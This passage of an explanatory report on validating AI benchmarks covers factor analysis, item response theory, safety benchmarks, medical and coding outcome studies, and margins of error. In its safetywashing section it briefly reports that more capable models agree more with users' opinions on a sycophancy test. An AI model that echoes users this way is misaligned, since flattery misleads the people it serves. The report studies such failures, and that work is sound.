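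Using fewer models saves money but makes the estimated correlation between benchmarks less certain. With 20 models, a correlation of 0.6 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.8, so the agreement could be weak or strong. With all 53, the interval is about 0.4 to 0.75. Both intervals are too narrow because the calculation assumes that models from the same family are independent.

A team with a new multiple-choice test of reasoning should compare it with a free-response test of reasoning and a multiple-choice test of something else. If scores on the new test correlate more strongly with scores on the second, format is probably affecting the results. The team should write down which correlations it expects before it sees any results, because people can explain almost any pattern afterwards.

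The existing benchmarks were not built to give a fully crossed design, but a team can create one by asking the same questions in several ways. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) proposes a matrix in which each construct is tested with direct, paraphrased and cross-lingual prompts. In its example, a model explains a Bengali idiom accurately when asked in English but fails when asked in Bengali, so a score from English prompts alone would overstate how well it understands figurative language. For GSM8K, a team could give every problem once with four options and once with a blank, then do the same for a set of factual questions. This would replace the numbers in the invented matrix with real ones, and the team would only have to write the wrong options.

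## Modeling the abilities behind benchmark scores

The 48 benchmarks in Desai and colleagues' main analysis form 1,128 pairs, too many to interpret one at a time. Faults in the two benchmarks, such as wrong answer keys or confusing instructions, also distort each correlation. Evaluators therefore look for a few *latent variables*, unobserved quantities that a statistical model infers from the pattern of scores. If a few abilities influence scores on many benchmarks, combining the scores can estimate those abilities better than any one benchmark can, because individual benchmarks' faults tend to cancel out.

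### How a factor model explains scores

The latent factor model treats each score as

score = loading × ability + error.

The *loading* is how strongly the benchmark depends on the ability, and the error covers everything peculiar to that benchmark. With several abilities, or *factors*, the model adds a loading × ability term for each. Here are invented loadings for four benchmarks, with scores and abilities in standard deviations from the average language model:

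| Benchmark | Factor 1 | Factor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Word problems | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Competition mathematics | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Law exam | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| History quiz | 0.1 | 0.8 |

A language model one standard deviation above average on factor 1 and one below on factor 2 should score 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 standard deviations above average on word problems and 0.7 below average on history. If the two factors are uncorrelated, the loadings also predict a correlation of 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.58 between word problems and competition mathematics, but only 0.16 between word problems and history. Together the factors account for 0.8² + 0.1² = 65% of the variation in word-problem scores.

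We can't tell from the scores whether factor 1 is "mathematics" and factor 2 is "knowledge", because other loadings fit the scores equally well. If we replace the two factors with their sum and difference, each divided by √2, word problems load 0.636 on the sum and 0.495 on the difference, while history loads 0.636 and −0.495. The predicted correlation between the two benchmarks is still 0.16. All four benchmarks load between 0.64 and 0.78 on the sum, so it looks like a general ability.

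In an *exploratory* analysis, the researcher estimates every loading from the data, then picks one of these equivalent descriptions by a rule, usually one that favors a simple table. In a *confirmatory* analysis, the researcher fixes some loadings at zero beforehand, for example by assuming that history doesn't depend on factor 1, and can then test those assumptions against the data.

### When the main factor may only be size

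Factor models come from research on people, who have no equivalent of a parameter count. Larger language models do better at almost everything, and the trend is regular enough that developers forecast performance from size. Researchers who run a factor analysis on model scores may therefore mistake the effect of size for an ability.

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Ryan Kearns suspects that this has happened twice. Burnell and colleagues found a factor they called comprehension, which correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac analyzed 591 models, found a factor that accounted for 66% of the variation in scores, and named it "Artificial General Ability".

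A factor that correlates with model size may still measure general ability, because larger models may be more able in general. In Ilić and Gignac's data, size explained only about 25% of the differences in the general factor. Kearns tested the role of size more directly by removing the part of each score that size predicts. The average correlation among 19 sets of puzzles then fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Size therefore explains some of the agreement between tests, but much of it remains among models of the same size. The rest could come from a general ability, better training data, or something else that parameter counts don't capture.

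### Kearns's structured capabilities model

Kearns's solution is to put size into the statistical model explicitly, as something that influences abilities. The calculation begins by transforming the scores, because accuracy can't rise above 100% and guessing keeps it above zero. If s is the score and c the share that guessing would get right, the core of the transformation is

transformed score = ln((s − c) / (1 − s)).

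On a task with five options, c is 0.2. A score of 60% becomes 0, 80% becomes 1.1 and 90% becomes 1.9, so a ten-point gain counts for more near the top.

Next, size informs each ability:

ability = weight × ln(number of parameters) + residual.

The residual allows two language models of the same size to differ in ability. Finally, the abilities inform each transformed score through loadings, as in an ordinary factor model:

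transformed score = sum of (loading × ability) + error.

The main alternative, observational scaling laws (Ruan et al., 2024), uses principal component analysis to compress benchmark scores into a few numbers and predicts other scores from them. Principal component analysis has no error term, so the effect of a benchmark's confusing instructions is counted as part of a model's ability. An ordinary factor model has an error term but doesn't account for model size.

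Kearns compared the approaches on the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public collection of results for open models. The data cover 4,395 language models on 19 multiple-choice subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, which include counting objects, spotting sarcasm and following objects as people swap them. Each analysis used five factors. The table gives the misfit (RMSEA), which by convention is acceptable up to 0.10 and excellent up to 0.06. It also gives the largest factors' shares of the variation that the subtasks have in common, and how well model size predicts each factor (R²).

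| Statistical model | Misfit | Shares of the largest factors | R² with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores, size left out | 0.088 | 72%, 16% | 0.474, 0.419 |
| Transformed scores, size left out | 0.062 | 41%, 37%, 14% | 0.534, 0.372, 0.385 |
| Transformed scores, size included (Kearns's model) | 0.068 | 41%, 36%, 14% | 0.379, 0.554, 0.416 |

Kearns concludes that including size shows that the dominant factor is an illusion. The table doesn't support this, because the 72% factor had already split in two when Kearns transformed the scores without including size. Adding size barely changed the shares, and the factors still track size about as closely as before.

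Including size improved two measures that reward fit and penalize extra parameters. One of them, the Akaike information criterion, fell from 222,038 to 218,743, and lower is better. The plain misfit rose, probably because the statistical model must also account for how each of the 19 subtasks relates to size, with only five more parameters. The results support including size if the aim is to explain how abilities grow, but they don't show that the resulting abilities are independent of size.

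In a second experiment, Kearns hid one subtask at a time and estimated abilities from the other 18. Kearns then used the weakest 80% of language models on the hidden subtask to learn how scores on it depend on those abilities, and predicted the scores of the strongest 20%. The average squared error was 1.156 for the structured model, 1.473 for observational scaling laws and 3.561 for size alone. Abilities clearly predict scores better than size does, but the structured model's advantage over observational scaling laws is less certain (p = 0.637). It had the lower error on 12 of 19 subtasks, and about 70% of the difference in average error came from a single subtask, which involved working out when somebody was free.

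The sample is also less informative than its size suggests. Kearns kept every model with complete results, whereas Ilić and Gignac cut 3,862 models from an earlier version of the leaderboard to 591 because so many were near-duplicates.

### Modeling each answer with several abilities

Factor models of this kind start from total scores, so they can't show that two halves of a benchmark measure different things. Multidimensional item response theory works with single answers. It extends the one-parameter formula that Desai and colleagues used, giving each language model several abilities and each item a weight for each ability. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, a 2026 paper on tests that combine images and text, states the formula as

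P(correct) = σ(a·θ − b),

where θ is the list of the model's abilities, a is the item's list of weights, and b sets its difficulty. The product a·θ multiplies each ability by its weight and adds the results. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) calls the weights loadings, as in factor analysis.

Suppose an item has a weight of 1.5 on reasoning and 0.3 on safety, with b = 1. A language model with reasoning 2 and safety 0 has a·θ − b = 3 − 1 = 2, which gives an 88% chance of success. A model with reasoning 0 and safety 2 has a·θ − b = 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, which gives a 40% chance. If this item came from a safety benchmark, the first model would look safer even though it is lower on safety.

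The formula also assumes that strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. With a safety of 10, the second model would also reach 88%. That is unrealistic for a question that requires both abilities, because a model that loses track of who did what can't reliably pick the right person, even if it is free of stereotypes.

Ai2's BenchMIRT applied this approach to more than 34,000 items from 16 benchmarks. Six of the benchmarks test general reasoning, and the other ten come from Ai2's safety suite. Ai2 did not label the benchmarks by ability, but the analysis separated safety from general reasoning each time Ai2 reran it from scratch.

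Most benchmarks aligned with the ability their creators intended. BBQ was an exception, as in Desai and colleagues' relabeling test.

WildJailbreak contains harmful prompts that try to get around a model's safety training and harmless prompts that only look suspicious. Success on the harmful prompts was associated mainly with safety, and success on the harmless ones mainly with general reasoning. If a model's average score on WildJailbreak rises by five points, its developer can't tell from that average whether the model has become better at resisting attacks or at recognizing harmless requests.

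Scores on WMDP, a set of questions on dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, also correlated mainly with reasoning, but negatively. WMDP counts a refusal or a wrong answer as safe, so models that reasoned better tended to get lower safety scores.

### Shorter tests

Once an evaluator knows how items behave, many of them turn out to be nearly useless for comparing models. With one ability, the information an item gives about a test-taker is

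information = a² × P × (1 − P),

where a is the item's weight and P is the chance of success. An item that a model has a 50% chance of passing gives about five times as much information as an equally weighted one that it has a 95% chance of passing. Ai2 found that a tenth of the items was often enough to preserve how language models compare in ability.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also replaced about 5,000 items from their eight safety benchmarks with three tests of 25 items each. They checked these tests on language models that they had not used to choose the items. The test for refusal strictness had a typical error of 0.047, compared with 0.062 for 25 random items. The test for contextual harm was only slightly better than random selection, with an error of 0.065 compared with 0.067. They also tried adaptive tests, which choose each question based on the answers so far. With ten questions,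 adaptive tests did 18–34% better than random selection on three benchmarks, but with 50 questions, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight. Careful selection is therefore most useful for very short tests, such as those a developer might run every day during training.

Choosing the best items also requires data from enough language models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves. The 25 AdvBench items that best separated the models in one half kept only 28% of their power to separate models in the other. A statistical correction that pulls extreme estimates toward typical values raised this to 68%.

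A short test that reproduces a benchmark's score also reproduces its faults. A tenth of BBQ's items, for example, would still mostly track reasoning rather than social bias. An evaluator could instead keep only the items that depend on the intended ability, but this might remove part of the construct. Dropping WildJailbreak's harmless prompts would make it a purer test of resistance to attacks, but it would no longer test whether a model refuses too much.

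### Whether safety scores track general capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) drew wide attention to safety benchmarks that really measure capability. The title is their word for presenting general improvements in a model as progress on safety. To look for the problem, they computed the first principal component of 26 chat models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks. It accounted for 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score. They then correlated that score with the models' results on safety benchmarks, all scored so that higher meant safer.

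| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| BBQ, answer given in the text | Choosing the person the text identifies | 0.77 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Preferring stereotyped sentences | 0.29 |
| BBQ, answer not given | Saying "unknown" | −0.37 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 |

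For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. ETHICS and TruthfulQA thus correlated with capability at least as strongly as a typical capability benchmark did. More capable models did worse on sycophancy, agreeing with users more.

Ren and colleagues recommended that safety research concentrate on properties that don't improve automatically with capability. This is a sensible way to decide what deserves credit as safety research, but not whether a property matters. If a more knowledgeable model gives fewer dangerous medical answers, patients are safer even if safety research didn't cause the improvement.

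Their models are now more than two years old, and the pattern has held up only in part. BenchMIRT supports the finding that more capable models tend to score higher on BBQ, but it also found a distinct safety ability behind most of the benchmarks on jailbreaks and harmful content. Safety scores as a group therefore reflect more than capability.

Later work has also shown that the same model answers can support or contradict a charge of safetywashing, depending on the scoring rule. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, in which a model judges whether recorded runs by AI agents were unsafe. Average accuracy over safe and unsafe runs correlated at 0.71 with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but accuracy on the safe runs alone correlated at only 0.16.

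The choice of models mattered as much. The figure of 0.16 had been 0.85 when Wang and colleagues had tested nine models. With seven models, scores on R-Judge and AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, had a correlation of −0.64, which suggested a trade-off, but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random sets of seven models from the 18, a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. They also looked for common factors among their benchmarks, but a comparison with random data supported none, so they did not claim any.

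### From a factor to a construct

A factor is a pattern in a particular table of scores, so it can change when researchers add or remove benchmarks. Kearns found three sizeable factors within BIG-Bench Hard, while BenchMIRT groups that benchmark with five others under a single general reasoning ability. Both results can be right, because differences between kinds of puzzle stand out when the data contain only puzzles, but look small beside the difference between solving puzzles and refusing to write a phishing email. BenchMIRT's two abilities likewise match the two kinds of benchmark that Ai2 included.

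Which ability TruthfulQA measures is equally uncertain. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues assigned it to a truthfulness factor that was almost unrelated to refusal strictness, whereas Ren and colleagues found that it tracked general capability. These findings are compatible because Fonseca Rivera and colleagues included no general capability benchmarks. If they had, their truthfulness factor might have turned out to be general knowledge.

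Even the number of factors can depend on judgment. In the same study, one factor explained 47% of the differences in ability, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. One version of the comparison with random data supported three factors, and another supported two. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say they based the factor names on patterns they "eyeballed carefully", and the names could still use more validation.

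When researchers name a factor after seeing which tasks load on it, they can easily find a name that fits, and that name is hard to refute. Kearns's first factor loads most heavily on counting objects, reading tables, parsing dates and recommending films. Kearns describes these as simple enumeration, simple formula parsing and sentiment detection, which is closer to a list of the tasks than to a definition of one ability. If the factor had loaded on sarcasm instead, Kearns could have described it differently. Kearns nevertheless calls the factors construct-valid estimates, as far as this one benchmark allows, and recommends confirmatory analysis as the next step.

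Defining abilities before analysing the scores is more informative because the scores can then contradict the definition. Ilić and Gignac tried to sort leaderboard tasks into abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which Freiesleben suggests as the basis for a network of relations, but they could not get an acceptable fit. They adopted a simpler model instead, which produced their general factor. Their failure to fit the theory is a reason not to assume that human categories of ability will fit language models. It doesn't refute the theory for language models, because they tested only one leaderboard and its tasks may have measured the abilities poorly.

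In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart and colleagues had more success with HarmBench. They asked whether one tendency to refuse harmful requests could explain how 81 language models did on 398 items. HarmBench's creators had already divided the items into direct requests, requests within a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the answers and compared predictions by log-loss, which penalizes confident mistakes, so lower is better:

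| Abilities assumed | Log-loss |
|---|---|
| One ability (best version) | 0.322 |
| Three, found from the data | 0.284 |
| Three, defined by type of request | 0.258 |
| Seven, defined by type of harm | 0.255 |

The abilities defined beforehand predicted best, partly because they required estimating fewer numbers. The three defined by request type required 1,039, while the three found from the data required 2,631, which is a lot to estimate from 81 language models.

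The copyright items stood out most. The ability behind them correlated at 0.45 with the ability behind direct requests, while the abilities behind direct and contextual requests correlated at 0.79. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing song lyrics depends mostly on what a model has memorized. BenchMIRT also found that HarmBench's copyright items were much less related to safety than its other items, so the result is less likely to be an accident of one set of models. When Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright items, two abilities predicted only slightly better than one (0.278 against 0.293).

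These results are evidence against reading the HarmBench score as a measure of a single tendency to refuse. They don't show which tendencies it measures instead, because dividing the items by type of request and dividing them by type of harm worked almost equally well. To decide between the two divisions, an evaluator could write new items for which they predict different results, such as direct and contextual requests about the same cyberattack, and test them on language models not included in the original analysis.

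Whether models are matched on one ability or several affects comparisons between companies. Stewart and colleagues matched OpenAI and Anthropic models on a single refusal ability and found 13 items on which equally able models from the two companies still performed differently. When they matched the models separately for each type of request, only one such item remained. Some of the 13 may still reflect real differences between the developers, because matching on narrower abilities can hide such differences. The comparison was also small, with only 21 OpenAI models and 11 from Anthropic.

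## Checking whether scores predict performance in use

Most people who rely on a score care about how a model performs outside the test, in a hospital, an office or a software project. Agreement between benchmarks is not enough to show this, because the benchmarks may share a flaw. Medical exam questions, for example, give a model a written account of a patient that includes every symptom it needs. Two benchmarks made of such questions could rank models identically without showing which model does well when a patient forgets to mention the most important symptom.

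*Predictive validity* is evidence that scores predict an outcome outside the test, such as performance in real use. To gather it, an evaluator measures that outcome for systems whose scores are known and compares the two. Scores can fail to predict how systems rank or how well they perform. Suppose three models score 90%, 80% and 70% on a test and succeed at 60%, 50% and 40% of real tasks. The scores rank the models correctly, so they are useful for choosing one, but they overstate each model's success rate by 30 percentage points. Another test might predict the average success rate correctly but rank the models in the wrong order.

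### Starting from the claim

How much evidence an evaluator needs depends on the claim, so *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) recommends stating the claim first. Like Messick and Kane, it validates what people infer from a score, so the same score can support one claim but not another.

The next step is to decide whether the claim concerns a construct or a *criterion*, their term for something an evaluator can measure directly, such as accuracy on the questions in a particular textbook. If it concerns a criterion, the evaluator asks whether the test measured that criterion or a different one. Here is how the evidence changes for claims based on a model's score on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad:

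| Claim | Main evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The model can solve olympiad problems | The test covers the relevant kinds of problem, and the result holds in other settings |
| The model can solve linear algebra problems from a textbook | The same, plus evidence that olympiad scores predict textbook scores |
| The same textbook claim, when nobody has textbook scores | Evidence that the olympiad measures mathematical reasoning, and that such reasoning leads to success on the textbook |
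| The model is good at mathematical reasoning | All of these kinds of evidence, above all evidence of construct validity |

Salaudeen and colleagues examine claims based on GPQA scores. GPQA is a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. If a model scores 85%, a narrow claim is that it can accurately answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in those three sciences. Much of the evidence for this claim already exists, because experts wrote the questions and experts do much better on them than other people do. An evaluator would still have to check that no whole subfield is missing from the questions, and compare the results with those from other science tests.

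The broad claim that the model has a general ability to reason needs all of the earlier evidence and much more. GPQA would have to cover the main components of reasoning, though even a perfect result would provide little evidence about common sense. Its scores would also have to agree with other tests of reasoning. The evaluator would have to separate reasoning from knowledge of science, since a model could pick many right answers from memory. Testing GPQA's questions on non-experts who could search the web was a start, but time limits may have made the questions harder for them.

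A hospital might want to infer from a model's GPQA score that the model will diagnose patients well. It could argue that the score reflects scientific reasoning, that scientific reasoning carries over to medical reasoning, and that medical reasoning carries over to diagnosis, but it would have to defend every step. If it has diagnostic results for enough models, it can instead check directly whether GPQA scores predict those results, without settling what reasoning is.

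The framework identifies the kinds of evidence a claim needs but not how much is enough. Salaudeen and colleagues call their own ratings of the GPQA claims subjective. They leave the amount of evidence required to decision-makers, who should agree beforehand on how much risk they accept and require more evidence when mistakes could do more harm. For example, evidence that is good enough for a puzzle game may be far too weak for deciding which patients to see first.

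### Exam questions and hospital records

Medicine is a good field for testing predictions because hospitals keep detailed records of real decisions. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, used the records of a large academic medical center to check MedQA, a benchmark of questions from the US medical licensing exam. For each question, they found ten doctors' notes in which the correct answer, a drug or a diagnosis, appeared in the assessment and plan. They tested seven models on the questions and the real cases.

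Their measure of prediction, α, is a model's accuracy on the real cases whose matching exam question it answered correctly. If exam success guaranteed success in practice, α would be 100%. The last column below follows from the other three and is not in their results.

| Model | MedQA | Real cases | Real cases, exam question right (α) | Real cases, exam question wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | about 9% |
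| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | about 26% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | about 18% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | about 41% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | about 19% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | about 39% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | about 11% |

MedQA scores were poor predictors of both the models' accuracy on the real cases and their ranking. Every model was less accurate on the real cases than on the exam, by 6 to 43 percentage points, and the rank correlation between the first two columns is about zero. Seven models are too few to estimate a correlation well, but Llama 3 ranked sixth on the exam and first on the real cases.

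Alaa and colleagues also conclude that a correct exam answer says little about the matching real cases, because α is only slightly higher than a model's overall accuracy on real cases. That comparison hides much of the difference, since the overall figure already includes the cases that α counts. For PMY MedLlama,

0.36 = 0.75 × 0.45 + 0.25 × β,

so its accuracy after a wrong exam answer, β, was about 0.09, compared with 0.45 after a right one. If both accuracies cover the same questions, an exam answer was informative about the matching cases for most of the models, though hardly at all for GPT-4. MedQA may therefore help to identify which topics a given model is weak on, even though it was no use for choosing among these seven.

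Some of the drop has little to do with medical knowledge. Real notes contain many irrelevant details and no answer options. The models' MedQA scores also fell when Alaa and colleagues added more options to the questions. GPT-4 often gave no answer on the real notes, so its 28% partly reflects how often it answered. The matching is also rough, because two patients with the same diagnosis may need different reasoning. Alaa and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept, and the models are now old.

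They propose that hospitals test public benchmarks against their own records and publish only the validation results, so that no patient data leaves the hospital. Benchmark developers could then compete on how many hospitals had validated their benchmarks.

### When members of the public use the model

A model that diagnoses accurately from a doctor's notes may still fail to help a patient who has to describe the problem. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomized trial at the University of Oxford with 1,298 UK adults, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right response to each. Four other doctors listed the relevant medical conditions without knowing the intended answers.

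Each participant worked through up to two scenarios as if they were the patient. They chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions that had influenced their choice. The team randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. The control group mostly used a search engine or a trusted health website. Each group produced 600 responses.

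| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right response |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a model chose the right response about as often as the control group, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

The conversations show where information was lost. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of them, partly because people left out symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with an incomplete description, and the person added more symptoms later in only seven of those. People then failed to pick out the correct suggestions. A model offered 2.2 conditions on average, about a third of them correct, and the conditions in people's final answers were correct only slightly more often (39%). The models were also inconsistent.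 When two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Bean, Payne and colleagues then checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these failures. They scored the models on 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in the scenarios. The scores were largely uncorrelated with people's results, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while people using it succeeded less than 20% of the time. They also replaced the participants with GPT-4o playing a patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and in 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario they chose the right response either every time or never. The scenarios in which simulated patients named relevant conditions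 more often were no easier for real people.

The trial is strong evidence that a high exam score is not enough to show that a model will help the public. It is weaker evidence about whether exam scores can rank models, because it included only three. The correlations are also imprecise, because they compare only ten scenarios for each model. The participants were not ill, and someone in pain might describe symptoms more carefully or less carefully. The team collected the data between August and October 2024, and current models may ask better questions. Someone would have to repeat the trial to check, because a higher MedQA score wouldn't show whether they do.

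AIhub's *Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions* (2026) attributes the gap to hidden assumptions about the conversation and how people behave. An exam score predicts how well a model will help a patient at home only if the patient reports the right symptoms and acts on the right suggestion. *Benchmarks Do Not Measure Deployment Readiness in Clinical AI*, a 2026 position paper, recommends using benchmarks to find promising models but not to justify using those models on patients. The Oxford results support not relying on benchmarks to justify use on patients. Alaa and colleagues' results are a reason for caution even about shortlisting models by benchmark, because a hospital that had shortlisted the top two of their seven models on MedQA would have missed the two that did best on real cases.

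### When a translated benchmark can replace a native one

Evaluators often test models in other languages by translating an English benchmark. A translated test contains the questions its English-speaking authors chose, so it may be a poor guide to how a model handles questions that Swedes or Estonians ask. In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) compared machine translations of MMLU, a broad knowledge test, with benchmarks that people had created in five Nordic and Baltic languages. They ran 29 models on seven pairs of benchmarks.

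They measured ranking agreement with Kendall's τ. Ignoring ties, τ is the share of model pairs that the two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A τ of 0.89 means that they rank about one pair in 18 in opposite orders, and a τ of 0.51 means that they do so for about one pair in four.

High agreement is easy to get when the models range from under 1.7 billion parameters to over 70 billion, as these did, because almost any test will put the smallest ones last. Thellmann and colleagues therefore asked whether the translated score improves a prediction based on size and reading comprehension in the same language. They fitted two equations for each pair:

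native score = a + b × log(size) + c × reading score

native score = a + b × log(size) + c × reading score + d × translated score

The improvement, ΔR², is the extra share of the variation in native scores that the second equation explains. They called the evidence robust if the improvement was statistically significant, the interval for d excluded zero, and the result held when they removed each model family in turn.

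| Native benchmark | τ | ΔR² (95% interval) | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish university entrance and professional exams | 0.89 | 0.128 (0.038 to 0.253) | Robust |
| Estonian school exams | 0.88 | 0.024 (0.010 to 0.044) | Robust |
| Lithuanian exam questions (INCLUDE) | 0.87 | 0.076 (0.021 to 0.148) | Robust |
| Norwegian broadcaster's quiz | 0.85 | 0.041 (0.009 to 0.087) | Robust |
| Danish citizenship and residence tests | 0.82 | 0.009 (0.000 to 0.027) | Marginal |
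| Estonian exam questions (INCLUDE) | 0.72 | 0.059 (0.000 to 0.199) | Marginal |
| Facts about Sweden (SwedishFacts) | 0.51 | 0.035 (0.000 to 0.163) | Not significant |

A translated test is a reasonable substitute when the native one covers similar school and university subjects. The translated and native versions of the Swedish exams had the same top five models. Conclusions are more likely to change when the native test asks about local people and events. Two of the five best models on SwedishFacts were not among the five best on translated MMLU, so a Swedish newspaper that used translated MMLU to choose a research assistant could easily pick the wrong one.

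Local content does not fully explain the results, since the Norwegian quiz contains plenty of it and still gave a robust result. SwedishFacts was also the only benchmark without answer options, so its low agreement may be partly a method effect. The translated score may still be useful for SwedishFacts, although the result was not significant. The estimated improvement is larger than the robust one for Estonian school exams, but far less certain. Adding answer options to the SwedishFacts questions and rerunning the same models could separate the effects of content and format.

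The outcome here is itself a benchmark. Thellmann and colleagues tested what they call *proxy validity*, which is whether one test can substitute for another. A native exam would still need its own check against real use.

### Passing the tests and getting code accepted

The maintainers of an open-source project decide whether to merge a proposed change, called a *pull request*, into its code. SWE-bench Verified scores changes with automated tests instead. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 AI-written pull requests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each one.

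Maintainers can disagree about good code, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that their projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate got an adjusted rate of 34/68 = 50%. On average, the benchmark scores were 24 percentage points higher than the adjusted rates and 35 points higher than the unadjusted ones. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

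Some of the rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke different parts of the code or did not fix the reported problem. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on nearly the same number of problems (61, 60 and 63), but GPT-5's code was substantially worse, which the benchmark score could not show.

METR does not conclude that the models could not write acceptable code, because each had one attempt, while a human developer usually revises a change after reviewers comment. In its main analysis, METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests, although OpenAI has found that tests written for one particular change can be too strict. In a small check of such failures, maintainers would have accepted a change for one of 27 problems. There were signs that acceptance was improving more slowly than benchmark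 scores, but they were weaker when METR included only models that had been the best at release. The newest model in the study is more than a year old, so the gap may have changed.

One response is to build the maintainers' standards into the benchmark. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks that maintainers designed for Cognition, a company that sells a coding agent. A solution gets no credit if it has any fault that would make a maintainer refuse to merge it, such as changes to unrelated files. The maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task. Blind reviews like METR's would show whether the resulting scores predict acceptance better.

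### Why good evidence about outcomes is hard to get

Outcome studies are slow compared with the pace of new models. The Oxford trial appeared in February 2026, about 16 months after its last participant finished, and by then newer models had replaced the ones it tested. People also change their behavior as models improve. METR had been running a randomized trial of whether AI speeds up software developers, who had to do some tasks without it. In its *February 2026 progress report*, METR calls the method unreliable because some developers declined to take part or held back tasks from the study. The missing people and tasks probably made the measured speed-up too small.

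The outcome can be a flawed measure too. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests by AI agents and found that their odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times those of human pull requests in the same projects. A merge therefore doesn't capture everything that makes code good. Whether code is merged can also depend on things unrelated to the code. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) found that maintainers' reasons for flagging or closing AI-written pull requests ranged from failed builds to "looks AI to me". METR avoided much of this second problem by hiding who had written the code, but a company that only counts merges can't avoid it.

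Some outcomes barely change when the model does. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-written article, describes a study by Yining Hua of Harvard. In June 2026 a US export-control order cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for about two and a half weeks, and most of its users in Anthropic's coding tool went back to the older Opus 4.8. The rate at which they got work merged hardly changed. This could mean that the newer model's higher benchmark scores made little practical difference, that reviewers' time limits how much work gets merged, or that developers saved their hardest tasks until the better model returned.

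A narrow range of scores causes a similar problem. If a hospital tries out only models that score above 90% on an exam, it will probably find little relation between exam scores and performance in the hospital, even if the exam would have screened out much weaker models.

A benchmark can also predict well for reasons unrelated to its stated construct. Suppose that scores on a medical exam predict how well models summarize hospital notes, but only because larger models do both better. Salaudeen and colleagues follow a school of thought that would accept the exam for this purpose, because a forecast can be useful even if no one can say what the test measures. That is reasonable for a hospital choosing among ordinary models of different sizes. But if a developer trains a small model on thousands of exam questions, the model's score will rise, but its summaries may not improve. An evaluator can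 look for this weakness by checking whether the score still predicts the outcome among models of similar size, much as Thellmann and colleagues did, and by repeating the check when developers start training for the test.

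## Reporting uncertainty and results for each part of a benchmark

Anyone who chooses a model by its score needs to know whether its lead could be chance, and whether the average conceals a weakness in the tasks that matter to them. In this invented example, two models take a test of 800 easy items and 200 hard ones:

| | Easy items | Hard items | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 40% | 84.0% |
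| Model B | 88% | 60% | 82.4% |

Model A leads overall but solves far fewer of the hard items than model B. B would lead if hard items made up more than about 26% of the test. A buyer who works mostly on hard problems should choose B, but couldn't tell that from the overall scores.

### The margin of error on one score

Benchmark items are usually a sample of the questions an evaluator could have asked. The *standard error* estimates how much a score would vary from one such sample to another. If a model gets a share p of n independent items right, then

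standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n).

A score of 80% on 500 items has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/500) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the result is 80% ± 3.5 points. If evaluators repeated the test with many fresh samples of items, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true accuracy. Halving the margin requires four times as many items.

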